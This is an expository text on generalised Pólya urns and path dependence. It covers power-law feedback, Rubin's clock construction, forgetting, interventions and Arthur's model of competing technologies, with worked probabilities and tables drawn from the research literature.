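The urn can be modelled by two independent clocks, one for each colour. Each time a clock rings, its colour gains a ball. When a colour has *k* balls, the wait until its clock next rings follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*k*ᵍ, so a colour with more balls gains them faster. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that however long a clock has already run without ringing, the remaining wait has the same distribution as a fresh one. So when red has *i* balls and black has *j*, red's clock rings next with probability *i*ᵍ/(*i*ᵍ + *j*ᵍ), which is also the probability that the urn gains a red ball next. The order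 in which the clocks ring therefore has the same probabilities as the order of the draws.

The average time that a colour needs to go from one ball to infinitely many is

1 + 1/2ᵍ + 1/3ᵍ + 1/4ᵍ + …

If *g* is above 1, this sum is finite. For *g* = 2 it is π²/6, about 1.64 units of time. Each clock therefore rings infinitely often within a finite time. The two clocks reach infinity at different moments, because two independent continuous times coincide with probability zero. When the faster clock gets there, the slower one has rung only finitely many times. The infinite sequence of draws is complete by then, so the losing colour is drawn only finitely many times. The same argument works with ten colours.

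If *g* is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, so neither clock reaches infinity in a finite time and both colours keep gaining balls forever. Iyer (2024) states the general criterion in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*. If a colour with *k* balls has weight *w*(*k*), the probability that one colour takes all but finitely many draws is one when the sum of 1/*w*(*k*) over all *k* is finite, and zero otherwise.

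The clocks also explain what happens at lower values of *g*. Compare how long red and black take to reach the same large number of balls. The difference between their times is a sum of independent random terms, and its variance is twice the sum of 1/*k*²ᵍ. If *g* is above 1/2, this variance is finite and the difference settles on a random value, which is almost surely not zero. What such a permanent difference in time does to the balls depends on how fast the colours are growing:

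- With *g* = 1, the number of balls of each colour grows exponentially in clock time. A fixed head start therefore becomes a fixed ratio between the colours, which is Pólya's random limit.
- With *g* between 1/2 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. A fixed head start matters less and less in proportion, so the shares become equal. But the head start never disappears, and one colour eventually stays ahead for good.

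If *g* is 1/2 or less, the difference in times has no limit and keeps changing sign, so the lead changes hands forever. Iyer's matching criterion for a permanent leader is that the sum of 1/*w*(*k*)² is finite.

| Power *g* | Final share of red | Permanent leader? | Draws for the trailing colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | One half | No | Infinitely many |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | One half | Yes | Infinitely many |
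| Exactly 1 | Random, anywhere from 0 to 1 | Yes | Infinitely many |
| Above 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes | Finitely many |

For *g* between 1/2 and 1, an observer can forecast the final shares with certainty but cannot forecast which colour will end up ahead. With *g* = 0.75 and a start of one ball of each colour, the lead after a million draws is typically tens of thousands of balls, or a few per cent of the total. In a market, whether this outcome counts as predictable depends on whether one cares about the firms' shares or only about which firm is largest.

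Pemantle describes how Khanin and Khanin applied the same model to biology. A young nerve cell has several similar outgrowths, one of which eventually lengthens rapidly and becomes the axon, the fibre that carries signals away from the cell. In their model, the chance that an outgrowth is the next to lengthen is proportional to a power of its current length. If the power is above 1, only one outgrowth keeps growing after some random time. If it is below 1, the ratio of any two lengths approaches 1.

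### How soon the winner emerges

With *g* = 2 and one ball of each colour, much of the uncertainty disappears at the first draw. The chance that red comes up every time is

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × …

because a colour with *k* balls facing a single opposing ball comes up with probability *k*²/(*k*² + 1). In Pólya's urn the corresponding product goes to zero. Here the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product has a positive limit, π/sinh(π), or about 0.27. (The function sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and the formula is a version of Euler's product for the ordinary sine.) Black has the same chance. So in about 54 per cent of runs, the colour drawn first takes every later draw as well.

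Rubin's clocks also give the probabilities for runs that take longer to decide. After the first draw, the colour that came up has an 88 per cent chance of eventually winning, and if it comes up again on the second draw, the chance rises to almost 98 per cent. In each case, the same draws in Pólya's urn would give the colour a lower chance of finishing with even a majority.

The losing colour gets at most one draw in 71 per cent of runs, ten or more in about 7 per cent, and 100 or more in a little under 1 per cent. Zhu proved that the probability that the losing colour ends with at least *n* balls shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵍ⁻¹, or 1/*n* when *g* = 2. That decline is slow enough to make the losing colour's average number of draws infinite, even though the most common number is zero.

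As *g* gets closer to 1, one colour is still certain to win, but it rarely does so early. With *g* = 1.1, the colour drawn first takes every later draw in only about one run in 12,000. Zhu also calculated the probability that the trailing colour holds at least a given share, such as 20 per cent, when the urn has *n* balls. That probability too shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵍ⁻¹, so for *g* = 1.1 the urn must grow about 1,000 times larger for it to halve. After a million sales, such a market might well still have two substantial competitors and no sign that one was bound to disappear.

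### With three or more options, shares can cycle

An urn with two colours and a continuous urn function always settles because the share of each colour moves along a line. To keep cycling, the share would have to keep passing the same points in both directions, but the drift at each point has only one direction. With three colours, the shares correspond to a point in a triangle, and that point can move in a loop without reversing.

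Benaïm (1997), in *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks and a Conjecture of Pemantle*, proved a general result about such processes, including urns with any number of colours. Late in a run, when each step is small, the shares follow more and more closely the path they would take without noise. In the long run, the random process therefore behaves in a way that the noise-free version allows. The shares may settle at a fixed point, but they may also keep moving around a loop forever.

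In the power-law urn with *g* above 1, one colour wins however many there are, so adding colours does not by itself produce cycles. *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (Costa and Jordan, 2020) studies urns with three colours that also affect one another. When the effects are symmetric, the shares always converge, either to equal thirds or to an unequal split. In an intermediate range of feedback, either outcome is possible, but the paper's two-colour model has no such range. When the effects are antisymmetric, so that what one colour does to another is the reverse of what it receives, the shares can cycle forever.

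Benaïm's own example shows how this happens. It is a reinforced random walk rather than an urn, because the next step depends on the walker's current state as well as on the past shares. The walker moves among three states, and the chance of going to a state is proportional to the number of past visits to it multiplied by a fixed weight for that move. Staying put has weight 2. The moves from state 1 to 3, from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1 each have a weight that we can take to be 2.5, and the reverse moves have weight 1.

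Suppose that nearly all visits so far have been to state 1. The walker then goes to state 3 with a probability of about 2.5/2 = 1.25 times that state's current share of visits, and usually comes straight back. State 3's share therefore grows, while state 2's shrinks because it gets only half its share of new visits. Eventually state 3 dominates. State 2's share then grows while state 1's shrinks, until state 2 dominates and state 1 begins to recover.

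Each period of dominance lasts far longer than the one before, because the next state has to recover from an even smaller share. Someone observing the walk during one of these periods could easily mistake it for lock-in. They would nearly always be right to predict that the dominant state would still be dominant after the next thousand steps, even though another state would eventually replace it.

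Pemantle had conjectured that the shares in such walks always approach the set of fixed points, and had proved it for symmetric weights, where a move from one state to another has the same weight as the move back. In that case some quantity always increases along the noise-free path, so the path can never return to an earlier point. Benaïm's example disproved the conjecture for asymmetric weights, because its shares cycle forever with positive probability from any start in which all three states have some share. With the favoured weight at 2.5, equal thirds is also an attractor and runs converge to it with positive probability, so chance decides whether a run of this walk settles.

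## What makes the outcome easier to predict or change

In the power-law and majority urns, neither colour has a built-in advantage, and nobody intervenes once drawing begins. In real markets, one option may be better than another, some people choose without looking at what others chose, old choices lose their influence, and firms and governments intervene. Small changes to the urn can represent each of these differences, and calculations with the modified urns show which ones make the outcome easier to forecast and how soon.

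### A better option under linear feedback

Start with one red ball and one black, and let each red draw add 1.1 balls and each black draw add 1. (Fractions of a ball do no harm. Starting with ten of each and adding 11 or 10 gives the same process.)

If Rubin's clocks time the draws, the number of red balls grows in proportion to *e*¹·¹ᵗ and the number of black balls in proportion to *e*ᵗ, each multiplied by a random factor that depends mostly on early luck. Pemantle uses this to show that the number of red balls divided by the 1.1th power of the number of black balls almost surely converges to a positive value. The ratio of black balls to red therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power −1/11. Red's share almost surely goes to one, but the urn must grow about 2¹¹ = 2,048 times larger to halve that ratio.

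An observer who knows that red is 10 per cent better can therefore be certain that red will eventually win, but black may stay ahead for a very long time. After a million draws, red is ahead in about three runs out of four. If early luck gives black 90 of the first 100 balls, red typically doesn't catch up until the urn holds more than 600 billion balls.

Red's advantage shows sooner when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 100 of each colour, red's share after a million draws is about 69 per cent, and 95 per cent of runs fall between about 63 and 75 per cent. An observer can therefore forecast red's share at that point, even though it is still far from its limit of 100 per cent.

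*On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) measures the length of a contest by the time of the last tie, after which one colour leads for good. Each colour in the model has a fixed quality, which multiplies its chance of being drawn. If the qualities are equal and feedback is linear, the probability of another tie after *t* draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, so it halves when *t* quadruples. If red is 10 per cent better and starts with one ball, the probability shrinks no faster than 1/*t*⁰·¹, so halving it takes at least about 1,000 times as many draws.

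A small difference in quality between the colours makes the winner certain but the contest longer. An early leader often stays ahead forever when the colours are equal, but when one is better, it eventually overtakes the other in every run where it falls behind. Ties are rare in such contests, so the worse colour can look like the settled winner for most of the time before the better one overtakes it.

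Predictability depends on the difference between the colours' average additions. *A Central Limit Theorem and Its Applications to Multicolor Randomly Reinforced Urns* (Berti, Crimaldi and colleagues, 2011) studies urns in which each draw adds a random number of balls. If the average is the same for both colours, the final share is random, as in Pólya's urn, even if one colour's additions vary much more. For a broad class of urns with unequal and random additions, *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves that the suitably scaled numbers of balls converge, but the proof gives no general way to calculate the odds of the possible limits.

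Designers of medical trials face this problem when they don't know which of two treatments is better. Suppose one succeeds in 55 per cent of patients and the other in 50 per cent. A doctor could draw a ball from an urn to choose each patient's treatment and add a ball of the same colour after each success. Nearly all patients would eventually get the better treatment, but the fraction getting the worse one would shrink slowly, as the number of patients to the power −1/11.

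Wei and Durham proposed a different urn in 1978, which Pemantle also describes. In its simplest form, a success adds a ball for the treatment used and a failure adds a ball for the other one, which keeps either treatment from taking over. With the same success rates, the share of patients who get the better treatment settles at about 53 per cent in every run, and after 1,000 patients it is typically within 2 percentage points of that. The second urn is far more predictable, but it keeps giving the worse treatment to nearly half of the patients, however long the process runs.

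Even under linear feedback, the better option is certain to win only if each success does not shift the shares too much. Pemantle reports a result by Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès about an investor with two investments. On day *n*, the investor checks one, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the portfolio. If it has done well, the investor moves a fraction *C*/(*n* + *C*) of the other holding into it. With *C* = 1, the model is the same as the first trial urn. If the better investment does well on 55 per cent of days, the whole portfolio can end up in the worse one once *C* reaches 1/0.55 (about 1.8).

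### When the worse option can win

If feedback is weaker than linear, it magnifies a difference in quality but leads to the same final split in every run. Suppose a colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to its quality times its number of balls raised to the power *g*. When *g* is below 1 and red is *r* times as good as black, the final ratio of red to black balls is *r* raised to the power 1/(1 − *g*). A 10 per cent advantage gives red about 55 per cent of the balls when *g* is 0.5 and 72 per cent when *g* is 0.9.

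If *g* is above 1, the worse option can win by chance. Suppose *g* = 2, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and black is half as good as red. When black has *k* balls and red still has one, the next ball is black with probability ½*k*²/(½*k*² + 1). The probability that black takes every draw is the product of these factors, 1/3 × 2/3 × 9/11 × …, or about 0.10. Using Rubin's clocks, we can also include runs in which red first gains some balls, which brings black's total probability of winning to about 0.20.

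With ten balls of each colour at the start, black wins in fewer than one run in 100. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) proved a general version of this in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. The winner is random under superlinear feedback, but when the starting numbers are large, an observer can predict it with high probability from the starting shares. In the example, black needs more than twice as many balls as red, because the count is squared and doubling it therefore more than makes up for black's halved quality.

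The lead a worse option needs gets smaller as feedback gets stronger. An option half as good needs 67 per cent of the balls when *g* = 2 but only 59 per cent when *g* = 3. Gottfried and Grosskinsky found that the required share does not depend on quality if an option's attractiveness grows exponentially with its number of balls. When such a market starts with large numbers of adopters, a forecaster can therefore base a forecast on how many each option has, without knowing its quality.

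Options can also differ in how strongly past success increases their chance of further success, and this difference can outweigh a large lead. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a theorem for two colours with different powers. If a colour with power 1.5 starts with a million balls, a colour with power 2 needs only about 500 to have an even chance of winning. The second colour gains slowly at first, but each new ball helps it more than a new ball helps its rival.

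### Choices that ignore history

A process becomes more predictable when some choices ignore what came before. If a fraction *e* of draws are fair coin tosses and the rest follow Pólya's rule, the urn function is *f*(*x*) = *e*/2 + (1 − *e*)*x*. For any *e* above zero, this equals *x* only at one half, so the share *x* converges to one half in every run.

The slope there is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of choices that ignore history, so the average distance from one half shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵉ as the number of balls *n* grows. If *e* is 1 per cent, the urn must grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to halve that distance.

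The table shows this for runs that start with one ball of each colour. The last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) distance of red's share from one half, in percentage points.

| Choices that ignore history | Growth that halves an average lead | Distance after 100 draws | Distance after a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never halves | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| 1% | About 10³⁰ times | 27.9 | 25.7 |
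| 10% | 1,024 times | 22.4 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 16 times | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4 times | 9.5 | 0.2 |

By Arthur's definition, all the urns in the table except the first are predictable. But the urn with 1 per cent of independent choices, like Friedman's urn, is predictable only in the limit, not over any practical horizon. After a million draws, the forecast of one half still misses by 26 points, almost as much as for Pólya's urn. The current share is a much better guide to later shares. If red has 80 per cent after a million draws, its expected share after two million is 79.8 per cent.

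If 60 per cent of the choices made independently of the crowd are red, every run ends at 60 per cent red. This follows from Franchini's result, which gives the limit for any urn function that is a straight line with slope below 1. A minority that ignores the crowd therefore determines the final share of red, although a small minority takes a very long time to do so.

Stronger feedback requires a larger fraction of independent choices to keep an even split stable. With squared feedback, if a fraction *e* of choices ignore history, the slope at one half is 2(1 − *e*), so an even split is stable only if *e* is more than half. If *e* is 10 per cent, red's share settles at about 95 or 5 per cent, and chance determines which.

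The fraction of independent choices also must not shrink too quickly as the process grows. In Pólya's own urn, a draw that lands on one of the two original balls is an independent choice, since it is equally likely to be red or black. But after *n* draws, the chance of landing on an original ball is only 2/(*n* + 2), which falls too fast for these draws to pull the share back to one half.

Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, found the same weakness in an urn that produces new colours. Fred Hoppe introduced this urn in 1984 to model neutral drift in evolution, in which shares change through random sampling alone. It contains one special ball, and drawing that ball adds a ball of a colour not seen before. Any other draw follows Pólya's rule. The chance of a new colour at the *n*th draw is 1/*n*, so about nine colours appear in the first 7,000 draws, and the late ones start with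 a single ball when earlier colours may have thousands. In one simulation of that length, a single colour held more than half of the balls.

Marengo and Zeppini made new colours keep appearing by reinforcing novelty. In one version, every new colour adds another special ball. The urn then keeps producing new colours at a much higher rate, and the share of every existing colour declines steadily instead of settling at a positive value. In another version, a new colour adds a special ball only if it is better than average, and periods of rapid innovation alternate with periods in which established colours compete.

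### When old draws lose their weight

Forgetting makes Pólya's urn more dependent on its history. If every ball loses 2.5 per cent of its weight at each draw, before a new ball of weight one is added, the total weight levels off at 40, because 2.5 per cent of 40 is one.

The expected share of red after each draw still equals the present share, so the share is still a bounded martingale and must converge. But the steps no longer shrink as the run goes on, because each draw moves the share 2.5 per cent of the way to one if it is red, or to zero if it is black. The share can therefore settle only at zero or one, where nearly all draws have the same colour. From an even split, this typically takes about 2,000 draws. Each colour's probability of winning equals its starting share.

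Pemantle proved the general criterion in 1990, using the size of each addition as a fraction of what the urn already holds. The share is certain to end at zero or one if and only if the squares of these fractions add up to infinity. In the ordinary urn, the fractions are about 1/*N*, and their squares have a finite sum. With forgetting, every fraction is about 1/40, so the sum is infinite.

A small permanent stock of balls prevents the share of red from ever settling. *The Rescaled Pólya Urn* (Aletti and Crimaldi, 2019) analyses an urn in which some balls keep their weight forever while the weight of later additions fades. With one permanent ball of each colour and the same 2.5 per cent rate of forgetting, the share of red fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and a lead halves in about 580 draws on average.

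The proportion of red among all draws so far does settle at one half in every run of this urn, so an observer can forecast the long-run average but not the share at a distant date. Aletti and Crimaldi suggest that the model fits customers' choices between brands with loyalty points and the mood of successive posts on a social network, where people respond mostly to the latest posts.

Lock-in also depends on the speed of forgetting. *By Force of Habit* (2020) models a person who finds an option more attractive the more often they have chosen it. If the effect of past choices fades quickly, the person stays with one option for a finite time on average. If it fades more slowly than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since the choice, the person can get stuck with one option forever. Forgetting helps this person leave an option, but it locks the urn without permanent balls into one colour. This is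 because an option the person has not tried for a long time can still attract them, whereas a colour that has lost its weight is almost never drawn again.

Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, describe an outcome that is certain to happen but that nobody would observe. In their model, each of six people repeatedly picks two others to spend time with and favours those they have met most. Every meeting strengthens the ties among its three members by the same amount, and all ties lose a fixed fraction of their strength at each step. They proved that, whatever this fraction is, the six almost surely split into two groups of three that stop meeting each other. Every possible division has a positive probability.

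They also ran 1,000 simulations at each of several rates of forgetting. When ties lost 50 per cent of their strength at each step, the six people split into two groups in every run. When ties lost 40 per cent, the split happened within a million steps in 994 runs, and at 30 per cent it happened in only 13. At 20 per cent, all six people were still mixing when the simulations stopped.

Pemantle and Skyrms explain the gap between the theorem and the simulations in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*. Without forgetting, the state in which everybody mixes is stable. With slow forgetting, the group can leave that state only through a long run of coincidences that all weaken the same ties. The slower the forgetting, the less each step changes, and the more coincidences it takes. If the fraction lost per step is *x*, the waiting time is at least of the order of *e*ᶜᐟˣ for some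 constant *c*, so halving *x* squares this lower bound. Over any realistic period, the useful prediction is that the group will stay together, although it is certain to break up eventually.

### What a push can achieve

Someone who wants red to do better can add red balls from outside. If *m* red balls go into an urn of *N* balls with a red share of *x*, the share rises by

*m*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + *m*).

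In Pólya's urn, adding balls of one colour raises that colour's expected final share by as much as it raises its current share, because the share is a martingale both before and after the addition. If the colour starts with half the balls, adding 10 more raises its expected final share by 16.7 percentage points when the urn holds 20 balls, but by only 0.25 points when it holds 2,000. Whatever the urn's size, raising the expected final share from 50 to 60 per cent takes a quarter as many balls as the urn already holds.

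The later push is also harder to detect. In an urn of 2,000 balls, half of them red, chance will still move the final share of red by about 1.1 percentage points in a typical run, more than four times the effect of the ten balls, so nobody could tell from a single run whether the push had worked.

How much a lead helps a firm depends on how large later additions are compared with the starting stock. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, use this to calculate how much extra feedback a firm with a smaller lead would need to have the same chance of reaching a given level of dominance. If a firm starts with 60 per cent of a market and each addition is a tenth of the starting market, it ends up with more than 90 per cent in fewer than one run in 100. If each addition is as large as the whole starting market, it does so in about 30 per cent of runs, but its smaller rival does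 so in about 13 per cent. Stronger feedback therefore makes the leader more likely to dominate, but it also makes the lead less secure because the rival becomes more likely to dominate too.

With superlinear feedback, a push either changes the winner or makes no difference to the final shares. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a formula for large urns that start close to an even split. If the colours start with *N* + *d* and *N* − *d* balls and feedback has power *g*, the first colour's chance of winning is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *d*/√(*N*/(4*g* − 2)).

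With squared feedback and 1,000 balls of each colour, adding ten red balls raises red's chance of taking the whole market from 50 to about 65 per cent. In Pólya's urn, the same ten balls raise red's expected share by a quarter of a percentage point. In terms of Rubin's clocks, the extra balls give red a head start, so red wins the runs it would otherwise have lost by less than that head start, which are about 15 per cent of all runs.

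Once one colour is clearly ahead, pushes of the same size as earlier ones have little effect. The table compares pushes of different sizes in an urn of 1,200 red balls and 800 black balls.

| Black balls added | Black's expected final share, linear feedback | Black's chance of winning everything, squared feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | Practically zero |
| 300 | 47.8% | 0.02% |
| 380 | 49.6% | 24% |
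| 400 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 420 | 50.4% | 76% |
| 500 | 52.0% | 99.97% |

With linear feedback, every added ball has a little influence on the outcome, whereas with squared feedback the first 300 balls have almost no effect and the next 200 have nearly all of it. Someone who tests a small intervention, sees no effect and concludes that the outcome cannot be changed may have stopped just short of the threshold. The range over which the outcome switches widens only with the square root of the urn's size, so in larger urns it is a smaller fraction of the total and the switch is sharper.

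A lasting change to the rule for adding balls can affect the outcome more than adding extra balls once. Suppose a Pólya urn holds 1,000 balls of each colour, and from then on each red draw adds 1.1 balls instead of one. By the time the urn holds two million balls, red's share is about 66 per cent on average. Without that change, it would take about 920 extra red balls at the start to have the same effect. If 10 per cent of choices are made independently of the urn's contents, extra balls added at the start lose half their effect on red's share by the time the urn is about 1,000 times larger. Persuading the independent choosers to favour red has a lasting effect because it raises the share that red approaches in the long run.

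A lead that is certain to be lost may still last longer than any period of practical interest. When *g* is 1/2 or less, the lead keeps changing hands forever. Oliveira calculated in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* how long the first change takes when one colour starts with a clear majority. For *g* = 1/4, the time grows with the cube of the starting number of balls, so doubling that number multiplies the time by eight. An urn that starts with 600 red balls and 400 black typically reaches about two million balls before black first takes the lead. At *g* = 1/2, the time grows exponentially with the starting number.

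## Arthur's model of competing technologies

An urn function gives the chance that a newcomer follows the crowd, but it doesn't explain why anyone would. In Arthur's 1983 model, each buyer picks whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment, and the feedback follows from those payoffs. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of the version published in 1989, and scores of extensions of the model.

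Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers keep their old equipment until it fails, then immediately choose A or B and stay with it. Half of them are R-agents, who would choose A if neither technology had any users, and half are S-agents, who would choose B. An outside observer doesn't know the order in which buyers will choose, so to the observer each buyer is equally likely to be an R-agent or an S-agent.

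If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r n_A | b_R + r n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s n_A | b_S + s n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Returns to adoption are increasing if r and s are positive, constant if they are zero, and diminishing if they are negative.

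Arthur names several sources of increasing returns. One is learning by using, where experience with a technology leads to better and more reliable variants. Another is standardisation, since much of a standard's value depends on how many other people use it. Unit costs can also fall with volume, as when a railway carries more freight over the same track. Users and supporting equipment also adapt to a technology, as typists, teachers and employers did to one keyboard layout. But adoption can also reduce returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

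### A walk between two barriers

Under increasing returns, R-agents choose A until B's lead reaches D_R = (a_R − b_R)/r, the point at which their payoffs from A and B are equal. Likewise, S-agents choose B until A's lead reaches D_S = (b_S − a_S)/s.

Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its payoff, R-agents value A six units more than B, and S-agents value B four units more than A. Then D_R is 6 and D_S is 4. Suppose also that a buyer who finds the two equally good goes against their natural preference. At first, R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. If A gets four ahead, S-agents start choosing A as well, so its lead only grows and every later buyer chooses A. If B gets six ahead first, every later buyer chooses B.

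These two leads are absorbing barriers, which means that the walk can't leave one after reaching it. The walk is certain to reach one eventually, because nine R-agents in a row would take it to a barrier from any undecided position, and each successive group of nine buyers has a 1 in 512 chance of being all R-agents. The probability that no such group ever arrives is zero.

With diminishing returns, the barriers reflect the walk. If each earlier adopter of a technology lowers its payoff by one unit, R-agents choose B once A leads by six adoptions, and S-agents choose A once B leads by four. Neither lead can grow further, so after 1,000 adoptions A's share must lie between 49.8 and 50.3 per cent.

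With constant returns there are no barriers, and A's share behaves like the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin. After 1,000 adoptions, it is typically within 1.6 percentage points of one half.

This market is unpredictable because it combines increasing returns with buyers who have opposing preferences and arrive in an unknown order. If all buyers were R-agents, the first would choose A, which would make A even more attractive to the second, and the observer could predict the whole history despite increasing returns.

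### The odds and the waiting time

A's chance of winning follows from an old result about gambling known as gambler's ruin. Before lock-in, A's lead is as likely to rise as to fall, so it is a martingale, like the share of red in Pólya's urn. The expected lead when the race ends therefore equals the lead at the start, which is zero. If A wins with probability *p*, the final lead is D_S with probability *p* and −D_R with probability 1 − *p*, so

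*p* D_S − (1 − *p*) D_R = 0, which gives *p* = D_R/(D_R + D_S).

In the example, A wins with probability 6/10. Written in terms of the payoffs, the formula is

*p* = s(a_R − b_R)/[s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

A group is more likely to get its preferred technology if it cares less about what others use. If each earlier adopter were worth two units to R-agents instead of one, they would start choosing B when it was only three adopters ahead, and A's chance would fall from 60 to 43 per cent.

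The average waiting time can be found from the square of the lead. Each adoption changes a lead of *d* to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of the two squares is *d*² + 1. The expected square therefore grows by one with each adoption, so the average number of adoptions before lock-in equals the average square of the final lead. Here that is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24, which is also D_R × D_S.

How ties are treated makes a modest difference. If indifferent buyers kept to their natural preference, the barriers would be at 7 and 5, A's chance would be 58 per cent, and the average wait would be 35 adoptions.

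The average also hides a wide spread. Half of all runs lock in by the 18th adoption, but some take far longer.

| Adoptions so far | Runs not yet locked in |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

The table also shows that, in this example, 43 per cent of markets with 20 buyers would run out of buyers before locking in, while almost all markets with 100 buyers would lock in.

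The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces numbers from Arthur's 1989 article in which either technology needs a lead of 20 adoptions to lock in the market. Each technology is then equally likely to win, and lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average. The wait is long because it grows with the square of the barriers. If both groups in the first example cared twice as much about popularity, the barriers would fall to 3 and 2. A's chance would still be 60 per cent, but the average wait would fall from 24 adoptions to 6.

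Even a small majority of one type makes the winner much easier to forecast. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general gambler's ruin formula for unequal numbers. If *k* is the number of S-agents divided by the number of R-agents, A's chance in the first example is (1 − *k*⁶)/(1 − *k*¹⁰). This is 81 per cent when 55 per cent of buyers are R-agents and 93 per cent when 60 per cent are. Weaker feedback gives the majority more time to affect the outcome before the market locks in. If each barrier is at 20, a 55 per cent majority of R-agents gives A a 98 per cent chance.

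### Three kinds of returns

Arthur compared the three kinds of returns using the four properties defined in the first section.

| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient? | Necessarily flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Under diminishing returns, unlike under constant returns, a small subsidy eventually changes somebody's choice, because it moves a barrier slightly and the walk keeps returning to that barrier. But the subsidy may change only the number of adopters, without changing the long-run shares.

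Inefficiency is harder to see in the market with R-agents and S-agents because each technology suits one group better. Arthur's 1989 article gives a clearer example, in which all buyers are alike and B improves faster than A. The table, from Puffert's reproduction, shows the payoff to the next buyer of each technology.

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
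| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, so chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the second buyer, while B stays at 4, so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions the next buyer gets 19, but would have got 31 from B if all the earlier buyers had chosen it. A market can therefore lock in to a worse technology even when anyone who knows the table can predict the outcome with certainty.

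### How the model differs from an urn

Each adoption before lock-in changes A's chance of winning by the same amount in Arthur's market, whereas in Pólya's urn the first draw moves the expected result far more than the hundredth. With barriers at 6 and 4, each adoption raises or lowers A's chance by ten percentage points, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. After lock-in, a single adoption does not change the winner.

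The outcome in Arthur's model depends on the size of the lead rather than on the share, as it does in an urn. Suppose that A has 14 of the first 24 adopters. In a Pólya urn that started with one ball of each colour, a colour with 14 of the first 24 draws has a 79 per cent chance of finishing with a majority. In Arthur's market, A has already won because its lead has reached four, although its share is only 58 per cent. Every later adopter will choose A, so its share will be 90 per cent by the 100th adoption.

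Arthur's market can still be written as an urn, but with an urn function that changes as the market grows. After *n* adoptions, the chance that the next buyer chooses A is one half if A's share lies between ½ − D_R/(2*n*) and ½ + D_S/(2*n*). Above that range the chance is one, and below it the chance is zero. The range narrows as *n* grows, so the lead needed for lock-in shrinks as a share of adoptions. In the example, the range runs from 47 to 52 per cent after 100 adoptions, and from 49.97 to 50.02 per cent after 10,000.

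The sharp barriers exist because there are only two types of buyer. Arthur expected that if everyone had different preferences, more and more buyers would switch as one technology's lead grew. He thought that whether one technology then excluded the other would depend crucially on how far buyers' preferences for the two were correlated. In the urn papers he wrote with Ermoliev and Kaniovski in the 1980s, the chance of choosing each technology can be almost any function of the current shares.

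Dosi and Kaniovski (1993), in *The Method of Generalized Urn Scheme*, review how different adoption rules affect market shares. Following the majority of a sample of earlier adopters leads to a monopoly, as in Franchini and Balzan's model, whereas doing the opposite always leads to an even split. Buyers may also want stronger evidence for one technology than for the other, for example choosing A only if at least four of the five people they ask use it. A's share then tends to rise only when it is already above about 87 per cent, so A would probably lose the market even with an 80 per cent share.

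Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, extended the majority urn described earlier to larger samples. With samples of three, the market settles on one of two unequal splits if the chance that an adopter follows the majority is above 5/6, or 83 per cent. Their general formula gives a threshold of about 77 per cent for samples of five and 73 per cent for samples of seven. Asking more people therefore lets the market tip more easily, because a larger sample identifies the leading technology more reliably.

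Dosi and Kaniovski also describe two places, each with its own producers of A and B. Buyers compare the lowest price in each place, with some random error, then choose a place and buy the cheaper technology there. Each place can settle at either of two market shares, and all four combinations have positive probability. Chance can therefore leave the two places with different mixes of technology even when the same buyers shop in both.

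### Returns that level off

In Arthur's table, each new adopter adds the same amount to the payoff forever, but he acknowledged that the gains from learning can run out. If returns level off at different heights for the two technologies, the market gradually comes to resemble one with constant returns, and both technologies can survive.

The effect of a limit on learning depends on when the limit is reached. In the example with barriers at 6 and 4, if adoption can add at most three units to the payoff of either technology, it cannot overcome anyone's natural preference, and the market always splits evenly. If the maximum is five units, A can win over the S-agents, but only before B has built up a following of its own. This happens in one run in eight, and otherwise the technologies share the market. If the maximum is 100 units, one technology wins in all but about one run in 10,000, because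 lock-in nearly always comes long before learning runs out.

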